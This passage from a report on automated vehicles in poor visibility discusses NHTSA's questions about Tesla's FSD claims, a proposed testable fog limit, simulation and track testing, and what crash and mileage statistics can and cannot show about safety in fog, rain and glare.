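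In June 2025, a user posted a video and wrote that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla made its claim about "whiteout conditions" in January 2026, in response to a video a driver had recorded from inside the cabin. In late March, less than two weeks after NHTSA upgraded the investigation, Tesla posted that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions".

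These statements could be true in the sense that FSD may well switch on and steer in nearly any weather, because nobody has written an ODD that forbids it. But a system can operate in fog without detecting a stopped car in time. The whiteout video is weak evidence for a similar reason. Nothing was in the way on that one drive, so the video doesn't show what the car would have done if something had been. The driver's camera was also behind different glass from the car's cameras, so it may have recorded a better or worse view than they did.

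For each example statement, NHTSA asks whether it matches what Tesla designed the system to do and what the system has done in testing or use. It also asks whether the statement implies more automation than the system has, and whether Tesla has corrected it or plans to. Asking these questions does not mean NHTSA has found the statements false.

Before it opened the case, NHTSA asked Tesla in a May 2024 email to "revisit its communications" because they conflicted with its manuals, Krisher reports in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*. In 2025, Topka asked whether Tesla still stood by the manual's instruction to keep hands on the wheel, and how the company reconciled that instruction with its public statements.

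In other requests in the July letter, NHTSA comes close to asking Tesla for the ODD that a driverless company would have had to submit. The agency asks which kinds of poor visibility reduce FSD's ability to find a path, and which "environmental parameters", such as visibility range or fog density, separate mild cases from severe ones. It also asks for every way Tesla tells customers about these limits, before and after purchase, and for Tesla's assessment of how well customers understand them. Tesla could put such figures in the manual if it has them, but if it has none, drivers are deciding which conditions are suitable for FSD without limits defined by the manufacturer.

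NHTSA gave Tesla no extra time to answer on these points, but the answers were not public by early December. They may stay unpublished, as an earlier answer has. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of that earlier answer, so no public version exists. Confidentiality would be harder to justify for the new answers, at least on whether a public post was accurate.

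### Turning "light fog only" into a testable limit

Suppose a company runs driverless cars on city streets under a permit with the condition "light fog only". The clause below replaces those words. Its numbers are illustrative and assume the 200-metre lidar from the earlier calculations, but the form would suit other sensors.

| Part | Text of the clause |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Visibility, calculated as 3 divided by the extinction coefficient per metre. The lowest value on any 20-metre stretch ahead counts |
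| Measurement | The car estimates visibility ten times a second and subtracts an allowance for error, so that the true value is at least as high in 95 percent of cases. The company checks the estimates against a roadside visibility sensor |
| Entry | A car may begin or resume a trip once visibility has been at least 150 metres for five minutes |
| Speed | Below 150 metres, at most 25 mph, and less if the car can't stop within its detection range for a person in dark clothes |
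| Exit | Visibility below 100 metres for two seconds, or a detection range below 25 metres for any reason |
| Response | Slow to 10 mph, alert the fleet and remote staff, and leave the traffic lane within 200 metres. If the detection range falls below 10 metres, stop at once with hazard lights on |

The clause uses visibility because an inspector can measure it independently with a roadside instrument. Detection range matters more for safety, but only the car's software can report it from moment to moment, and that software may be what has failed. The formula also makes the limit usable at night, when nobody can look for a black object against the horizon. An entry threshold of 150 metres corresponds to an extinction coefficient of 0.02 per metre, and an exit threshold of 100 metres corresponds to 0.03 per metre.

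Every visibility estimate has some error, so the car adds an allowance to the limit. If the limit is 100 metres and the errors have a standard deviation of 15 metres, the allowance is about 25 metres, and the car leaves its ODD when its estimate falls to 125 metres. A more accurate method lets a company's cars keep driving in slightly thicker fog, which gives the company a reason to improve its method.

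At 150 metres' visibility, the lidar equation gives a range of about 60 metres. At that range, the stopping rule allows 45 mph on a wet road, which is above most city speed limits, so the clause needs no special speed limit when visibility is above 150 metres. At 100 metres' visibility, the equation gives 48 metres before accounting for backscatter, and track tests might find a range of 40 metres for a person in dark clothes, which would allow 36 mph.

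The clause sets the speed at 25 mph because fog can thicken faster than the car can respond. At that speed the car stops in about 21 metres on a wet road, so it can still stop in time if visibility suddenly halves to 50 metres and the detection range falls to 25. This margin also makes the two-second delay acceptable. The delay keeps a single bad reading or a puff of exhaust from ending the trip, and the car travels only 22 metres in that time.

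The exit threshold is lower than the entry threshold so that patchy fog doesn't make cars stop and start. The gap also means fewer cars are on the street if the fog gets worse, because in 120-metre visibility, cars already carrying passengers can finish their trips at reduced speed but no new cars join them.

The clause makes the car stop where it is if its range falls below 10 metres. The response begins at 10 mph because the car can stop from that speed in 5 metres, half that range. At 10 mph, the car takes 45 seconds to cover 200 metres, which is long enough to pass a row of parked cars and find a gap. If the exit threshold were 30 metres instead of 100, the car would have to look for that gap almost blind.

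The second exit condition covers mud on a sensor and a low sun, which a visibility limit leaves out.

Companies might object that fixed numbers penalise better sensors, so the regulator can require every ODD to fill in the same six parts but let each company justify its own values. A company with good imaging radar, for example, might prove that it can drive safely in visibility down to 60 metres. A stronger objection is that a strict limit causes more stops, and each stopped car is a hazard. This is a reason to choose the exit threshold carefully and to reduce speed first. It also partly supports Waymo's approach, which includes all fog and adjusts how the cars drive, though that approach would be easier to check if Waymo published the adjustments.

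### Fog that varies along one street

Suppose visibility along the next 100 metres of a street is 1,500 metres, except in a 30-metre stretch of fog where it is 50 metres. The average extinction coefficient is 0.0194 per metre, equivalent to a visibility of 154 metres. A clause based on this average would let a car begin a trip here and drive into the fog at the normal speed limit. If the clause instead uses the worst 20-metre stretch, where visibility is 50 metres, the car has to slow down.

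Under the worst-stretch rule, one small fog bank can close a street that is otherwise fine. A less strict rule could let the car cross a bank shorter than 30 metres at 10 mph without pulling over, provided it can still detect objects on the far side. It often can't, because a lidar pulse keeps less than 3 percent of its power after crossing the bank and returning. When it can't, the car should assume that the road it can't measure is at least as foggy as the last stretch it could.

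Fog readings from elsewhere help only a little, because fog that another car in the fleet measured ten minutes ago may have moved. They can justify ending automated driving earlier, but they shouldn't override a car's own measurement of thick fog.

Two cars 80 metres apart can therefore behave differently and both comply, one driving on at 140 metres' visibility while the other pulls over at 90. To check compliance, an inspector needs the visibility each car measured, with the time and place. California requires a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. A car that stops in fog and blocks the street without hitting anything doesn't trigger that requirement, so the clause should also require the company to save the data from every exit.

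## Testing in poor visibility and measuring crash risk

A company that sets its fog limit at 100 metres of visibility has to show that its cars drive safely down to that limit. Engineers usually start in simulation, where mistakes do no harm, and work towards tests in real fog, which they can't schedule. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* that virtual tests are cheap and repeatable but leave out some of the physics. Road tests include all of it, but they are slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly.

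### Simulation and added fog

A full simulation calculates the road, the traffic, the weather and the sensor data. Engineers can run the same pedestrian crossing in clear air and in ten densities of fog, and they know exactly where the pedestrian was each time. They can also let the simulated car crash, which allows them to test the whole system, from sensors to brakes, in situations too dangerous to stage.

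But a simulator's programmers may leave out real effects, such as water on the radar's cover. They also simplify the traffic. In FogDrive, the simulated dataset described earlier, one program drives all the surrounding cars by the same rules. Panwar and colleagues advise checking any FogDrive result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

Adding fog to recorded data keeps the real streets and road users. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* presents Clear2Fog, a program that estimates the distance to every pixel in a clear image and then applies the contrast law for a chosen visibility. For lidar, it calculates the weakened echo from each object and the echo from the fog in front of it, and keeps the stronger one. The recording still has a dry road, a clean lens and other drivers travelling at their clear-weather speeds. It also can't react to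 the car, so testers can use it to check whether the software detects an obstacle, but not whether the car would have stopped.

### From artificial fog to real fog

Clear2Fog trained detectors on up to 270,000 images from Waymo's public dataset, either clear or with added fog, and tested them on 1,140 real foggy images from northern Europe. The detectors trained on added fog were then trained further on real fog, once with the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and once with a rate ten times as high. The scores are mean average precision.

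| Trained first on | Score in real fog | After more training on real fog | Same, with ten times the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.065 | – | – |
| Artificial fog of one density | 0.063 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| Artificial fog of mixed density | 0.059 | 0.249 | 0.261 |
| Nothing (real fog only) | – | 0.255 | – |

The detectors trained only on artificial fog did slightly worse in real fog than the one trained without fog. An older fog simulation gave no advantage either. This weakens the encouraging result from FogDrive, where the fog was simulated in both training and testing.

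Fog can't explain all of the gap between 0.065 and 0.255, because the two collections also differ in their cameras and streets. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, lists sensor characteristics, object appearance and scene composition among the reasons detectors trained on synthetic images lose accuracy on real ones.

Training on artificial fog before real fog helped a little, but only at the higher learning rate. The largest gain, 0.012, came from the older simulation, not from Clear2Fog. The researchers compared these tuned detectors with a single baseline score, so part of the gain may come from the tuning.

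Realistic-looking fog is not evidence of a useful simulation. In a blind comparison, 22 people preferred Clear2Fog's images to the older simulation's 93 percent of the time, yet detectors trained on Clear2Fog's images did no better than those trained on the older ones. A manufacturer's convincing video of simulated fog is therefore weak evidence of how its cars will perform in real fog.

### Fog chambers and rain rigs

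Chamber tests expose real sensors to light scattered by real droplets. In such tests, researchers found that several lidars lost bright panels within 25 metres in dense fog.

The main limitation of a fog chamber is its length. In a 30-metre chamber with 200 metres' visibility, an object at the far end keeps 64 percent of its contrast, so a camera will probably detect it. Engineers can compensate by thickening the fog. At 50 metres' visibility, the same object keeps 17 percent of its contrast, as much as it would 120 metres away in the thinner fog. But at 30 metres it appears four times as tall and wide in the image as it would at 120 metres, which makes it much easier to detect. A chamber test can therefore match the contrast of a distant object, but it can match the object's apparent size only if engineers also use a smaller target.

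The rain a rig produces may also differ from its setting. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from two European facilities. At CARISSMA in Germany, a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced about 31. At PAVIN in France, a setting of 175 produced about 139, but a setting of 17 produced 19, so a single correction factor would not fix the error. By the ITU formula, a radar signal tested at CARISSMA's 50 setting would lose about 4.0 decibels on the round trip to a car 150 metres ahead, instead of 5.6. A company using that setting could believe it had tested up to the top of the "heavy rain" band when it had covered little more than half of it.

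Rain intensity alone doesn't determine what a sensor receives. In one chamber study that Xia and colleagues describe, the number of points a lidar recorded on its target fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour. The researchers had changed the nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops. A reader who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that lidar works better in very heavy rain.

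Xia and colleagues propose describing a test by the rain along the sensor's line of sight. They measured drops at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared them with about 10,000 samples of natural rain. Rain along the two most suitable paths corresponded to natural rain of 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour. Moving the target sideways could therefore change the equivalent rain intensity by more than a third, even at the same settings.

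### Closed tracks

On a track, engineers can test a complete car at speed against a dummy. Recent independent tests have mostly covered darkness, not fog or rain. The American Automobile Association (AAA, 2025) tested automatic braking for pedestrians in 2024 and 2025 models. Each car approached at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult dummy in ordinary or high-visibility clothing crossed its path, by day and by night.

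The cars avoided 60 percent of the night-time impacts, compared with none in AAA's 2019 test, according to Carrier Management (2025). AAA used the same procedure in both years, so the improvement is credible, but it tested only four cars. ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* reports that high-visibility clothing improved detection in some cases, but that in others the systems failed to recognise the pedestrian at all. A test with one bright, easily seen dummy may therefore not represent even the easiest case.

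Vehicles that perform well in daylight tests can still perform poorly in the dark. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a night test after crash data showed that automatic braking made no difference to pedestrian crash risk on unlit roads. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 12 vehicles earned only a basic rating or no credit at night, and eight of those had one of the top two ratings by day. Fog and glare also need their own tests, because good results in ordinary daylight don't guarantee good results in those conditions.

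Testers should also record where the sun is. Research cited in a University of North Carolina report (UNC, 2023) indicates that the sun's position could affect whether a driver assistance system alerts the driver correctly. Two runs on the same track may therefore not be comparable if they are an hour apart or in opposite directions.

A few successful runs are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If a car stops for the dummy five times out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, because a car that fails that often has a 5 percent chance of stopping five times in a row. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car fails less than 1 percent of the time takes 299 successful runs in a row.

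### Mark Rober's video

In March 2025 the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober published a video comparing a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot with a Lexus RX fitted with lidar. According to The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober*, the Tesla avoided a pedestrian dummy when it stood still, when it moved and when it stood in front of blinding lights. The Tesla hit the dummy in artificial fog and in heavy artificial rain, and drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. Tangermann in Futurism says the Lexus "aced the tests".

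Rober tested Autopilot, not FSD, which runs different software. One objection, published on the blog Brad Ideas, is that nobody should expect a system like Autopilot to handle such situations, and that the video should have examined the current state of the art. The result still matters to people who drive with Autopilot, but it doesn't show how FSD would have performed.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of lidar, because the two cars differed in their software and brakes as well as their sensors. Testing the Lexus with its lidar on and then off would have isolated that effect better.

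Rober's painted wall test shows that a camera system can mistake a picture for an open road. The test took place in clear air, so it isn't evidence about fog. Drivers don't meet such walls, and a child-sized dummy in the road is a much more realistic obstacle. The blinding lights were realistic for night driving but far weaker than direct sun.

People drive into fog and dust, and NHTSA is investigating crashes in which FSD did so. The fog test is therefore relevant, though Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) quotes a critic who called it irrelevant: "If you can't see through the fog, you wouldn't be driving." A fairer criticism is that artificial fog on an open track often forms a cloud with a sharp edge, more like smoke than fog that covers a whole road. To use the result, an engineer would need the visibility, rain rate, car speed and outcome of repeated runs.

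The same article repeats an allegation that Luminar, which made the lidar, sponsored the video. If true, this would be a reason for someone else to repeat the test, but it wouldn't prove that the result was wrong.

### Why road miles alone prove little

Supervised driving on public roads exposes the whole system to real fog, wet lenses and other drivers. But the human supervisor takes over when a crash seems likely, so a crash-free record partly reflects the supervisor's skill. Engineers can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done, but the simulator's errors affect that estimate.

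Crashes are also rare. If they happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). At one crash per million miles, the chance of 3 million crash-free miles is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. A company with 3 million crash-free fog miles can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its crash rate in fog is below one per million miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n miles without a crash, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

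If fog makes up 0.5 percent of driving, it takes 600 million miles in total to include 3 million miles in fog. Each crash along the way raises the number of miles required.

| Crashes in fog | Fog miles needed to show a rate below one per million | Total miles, if 0.5% are in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 600 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 950 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 1,260 million |

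Even a fleet that averages one crash per 2 million fog miles, half the target rate, has only a 22 percent chance of driving its first 3 million fog miles without a crash.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If 0.5 percent of those miles were in fog, that would be about 1.4 million miles. Even if no crashes had occurred in those fog miles, the data would show only that the rate was below 2.2 crashes per million miles. A third of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where fog is rare, so the true number of fog miles may be lower. The total also spans several years of software, so adding the miles together assumes that every version drove equally well in fog.

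Measuring the risk of fatal crashes takes far more miles. People in the United States drive nearly 100 million miles per fatal crash, according to federal data cited by InsideEVs. To show a lower rate in fog, automated vehicles would have to drive about 300 million miles in fog without a fatal crash, which would take about 60 billion miles of driving in all conditions.

If a car drove the roughly 250 foggy miles in California's required testing without a crash, that would show only that it crashes less than once every 83 miles in fog.

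A company can learn more from the same driving by measuring detection distance. Each parked car or pedestrian the vehicle approaches in fog provides a measurement, even if nothing goes wrong. If the system detects the obstacle early enough to stop in all of 300 independent encounters, the company can be about 95 percent confident that detection is late in fewer than 1 percent of such encounters. Sending test cars to foggy places also reduces the total driving needed. If fog made up 10 percent of their driving, 3 million fog miles would take 30 million miles in all.

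### The dawn and dusk result

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) published the best-known comparison of crashes by light and weather, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They collected 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles, about half at Level 4 and half at Level 2, and about 35,100 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California.

The main result is based on 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California, each matched with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same place or a similar one nearby, on the same type of road. The analysis controlled for the time and day of the week and estimated how strongly each condition was associated with the automated crashes. An odds ratio above 1 means that the condition was more common in the automated crashes than in the matched human ones.

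| Condition | Odds ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding's data contain crashes but no mileage, so these figures don't show that an automated car is five times as likely as a person to crash at dusk, although the two researchers sometimes describe them that way. Suppose human drivers have 95 crashes by day and 5 at dusk, while automated cars that cover the same miles have 19 and 4. The odds ratio for dusk is (4/19)/(5/95), or 4, even though the automated cars crash less both by day and at dusk.

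The dawn and dusk figure is also based on few crashes. In the full dataset, 3.5 percent of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9 percent of the human drivers' crashes, which is the opposite of the matched result. If 3.5 percent also applied to the 548 matched crashes, about 19 of them would have happened at dawn or dusk. Matching by time of day removes much of the difference in light between the two groups, so the estimate may depend heavily on season and on how each report described the light.

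Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that shadows, reflections and changing light may confuse sensors at dawn and dusk, but they did not test this. Glare from a low sun occurs while the sun is still up, so a crash report may record the conditions as daylight rather than twilight. The Rimrock crash happened just before sunset and could have been recorded as either daylight or dusk.

Automated and human-driven cars also differ in how fully their crashes are reported. California required companies to report even trivial damage to their test vehicles, while human drivers don't report many minor crashes to the police. Some crashes in the full dataset also happened while a person was driving the automated car, including 72 percent of the 67 in which a Level 4 vehicle ran into the back of another vehicle.

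Luis Ignacio Hojas, a lecturer at the Polytechnic University of Madrid, makes a related criticism in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024). He values the size of the dataset but says that the study doesn't describe the systems in detail or explain what went wrong. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars Safer Than Humans Except in Turns, Study Finds* reports objections to the small sample of automated vehicles and the reliance on companies' own reports. The result justifies investigating driving in low light, but it isn't an estimate of the risk from glare.

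### Newer crash data

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared 828 federal reports of automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones. This seems to contradict the earlier finding on turning, but Jang points out that the two studies define turns differently and answer different questions.

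Jang's work also shows why federal reports are a poor source on glare. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from the operators' narratives, and 86 percent of the lighting answers Jang could check were correct. That is not accurate enough for studying dawn and dusk, which account for only about 4 percent of crashes. The narratives also omit important facts. At least 18 percent of the narratives for crashes in which an airbag deployed never mention the airbag, so a narrative that doesn't mention the sun is weak evidence that there was no glare.

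Crashes in rain are also scarce. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) analyses 1,477 crashes of automated vehicles, of which 1,191 happened in clear weather and 54 in rain. About 10 percent of all the crashes caused injuries. If the share were the same in rain, there would be about five injury crashes to study.

*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), used mileage data for both Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers to compare their crash rates. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding motorways, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

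| Condition | Share of Waymo's crashes | Share of human drivers' crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 41% (26 crashes) | 27% |
| Wet road | 3% (2 crashes) | 5% |

Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by light or road surface, so these shares don't show relative risk. They can be combined with the overall crash rates to make a rough estimate for driving in the dark. If Waymo and human drivers drove the same share of their miles in the dark, Waymo's crash rate in the dark would be 52 percent lower than the human rate. If Waymo drove twice the human share, its rate would be 76 percent lower. Two crashes on wet roads are too few for a similar estimate. The study counts dawn and dusk as light, so it can't be used to check the 2024 result.

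*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, later filled one of these gaps by adding a new source of data on human mileage by hour and day. Waymo (2026) reports that over 127 million miles its cars had lower crash rates than human drivers in every time window, although its fleet drives four times the share of its miles overnight that the average person does. Waymo was studying its own cars, but the method is sound, and a comparison for fog would need the same kind of breakdown by visibility. Time of day can't substitute for glare, because glare also depends on the season, the clouds and the direction of travel.

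### The human baseline

None of these studies gives a human crash rate for fog or glare, so they can't establish whether automated cars do better than people in either. The human crash rate in fog is the overall crash rate multiplied by the share of crashes that happen in fog, divided by the share of miles driven in fog. If 1 percent of human crashes happened in fog, the overall rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles would imply 8.1 crashes per million fog miles if people drove 0.5 percent of their miles in fog, but 4.1 if they drove 1 percent. A small error in the estimate of fog mileage can therefore change whether an automated car appears safer than a person.

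Police records would understate the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that over half of all crashes in the United States in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, went unreported to police. But the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so an automated car that beats it in fog may still do worse than an attentive driver who slows down.

### Checking a maker's evidence

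*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains why crash counts need matching mileage. It cites RAVE, a published checklist for comparing automated and human crashes. Researchers following RAVE should match geography, road type, operating conditions and ODD. The table below extends that approach to other kinds of evidence a maker might offer for its system's performance in poor visibility.

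| What to check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Same sensors and software version as the cars on the road | An older version or a different product |
| Conditions | Measured visibility, rain along the sensor's path, and the sun's angle | "Heavy fog", or only the setting on a rain machine |
| Obstacles | Stationary, dark and small ones, including people | Only bright or moving vehicles |
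| Simulation | The maker repeated key results in real fog and reports the difference | Results from artificial fog alone |
| Number of runs | All runs and failures, with a confidence limit | One video, or a selection of successes |
| Speed | The car can stop within its measured detection range | An average detection score with no distances |
| Lost visibility | Detection delay, missed cases and false alarms | Only a statement that the system monitors its cameras |
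| Response | Time the driver had to react, or where driverless cars stopped and for how long | Only crashes |
| Mileage | Miles driven in fog, rain and low sun, by software version | Total miles in all weather |
| Human comparison | Same roads, conditions and reporting threshold | A national average, or crash shares presented as risk |
| Outside review | Independent researchers can examine the data and repeat the analysis | Only the maker's summary is available |
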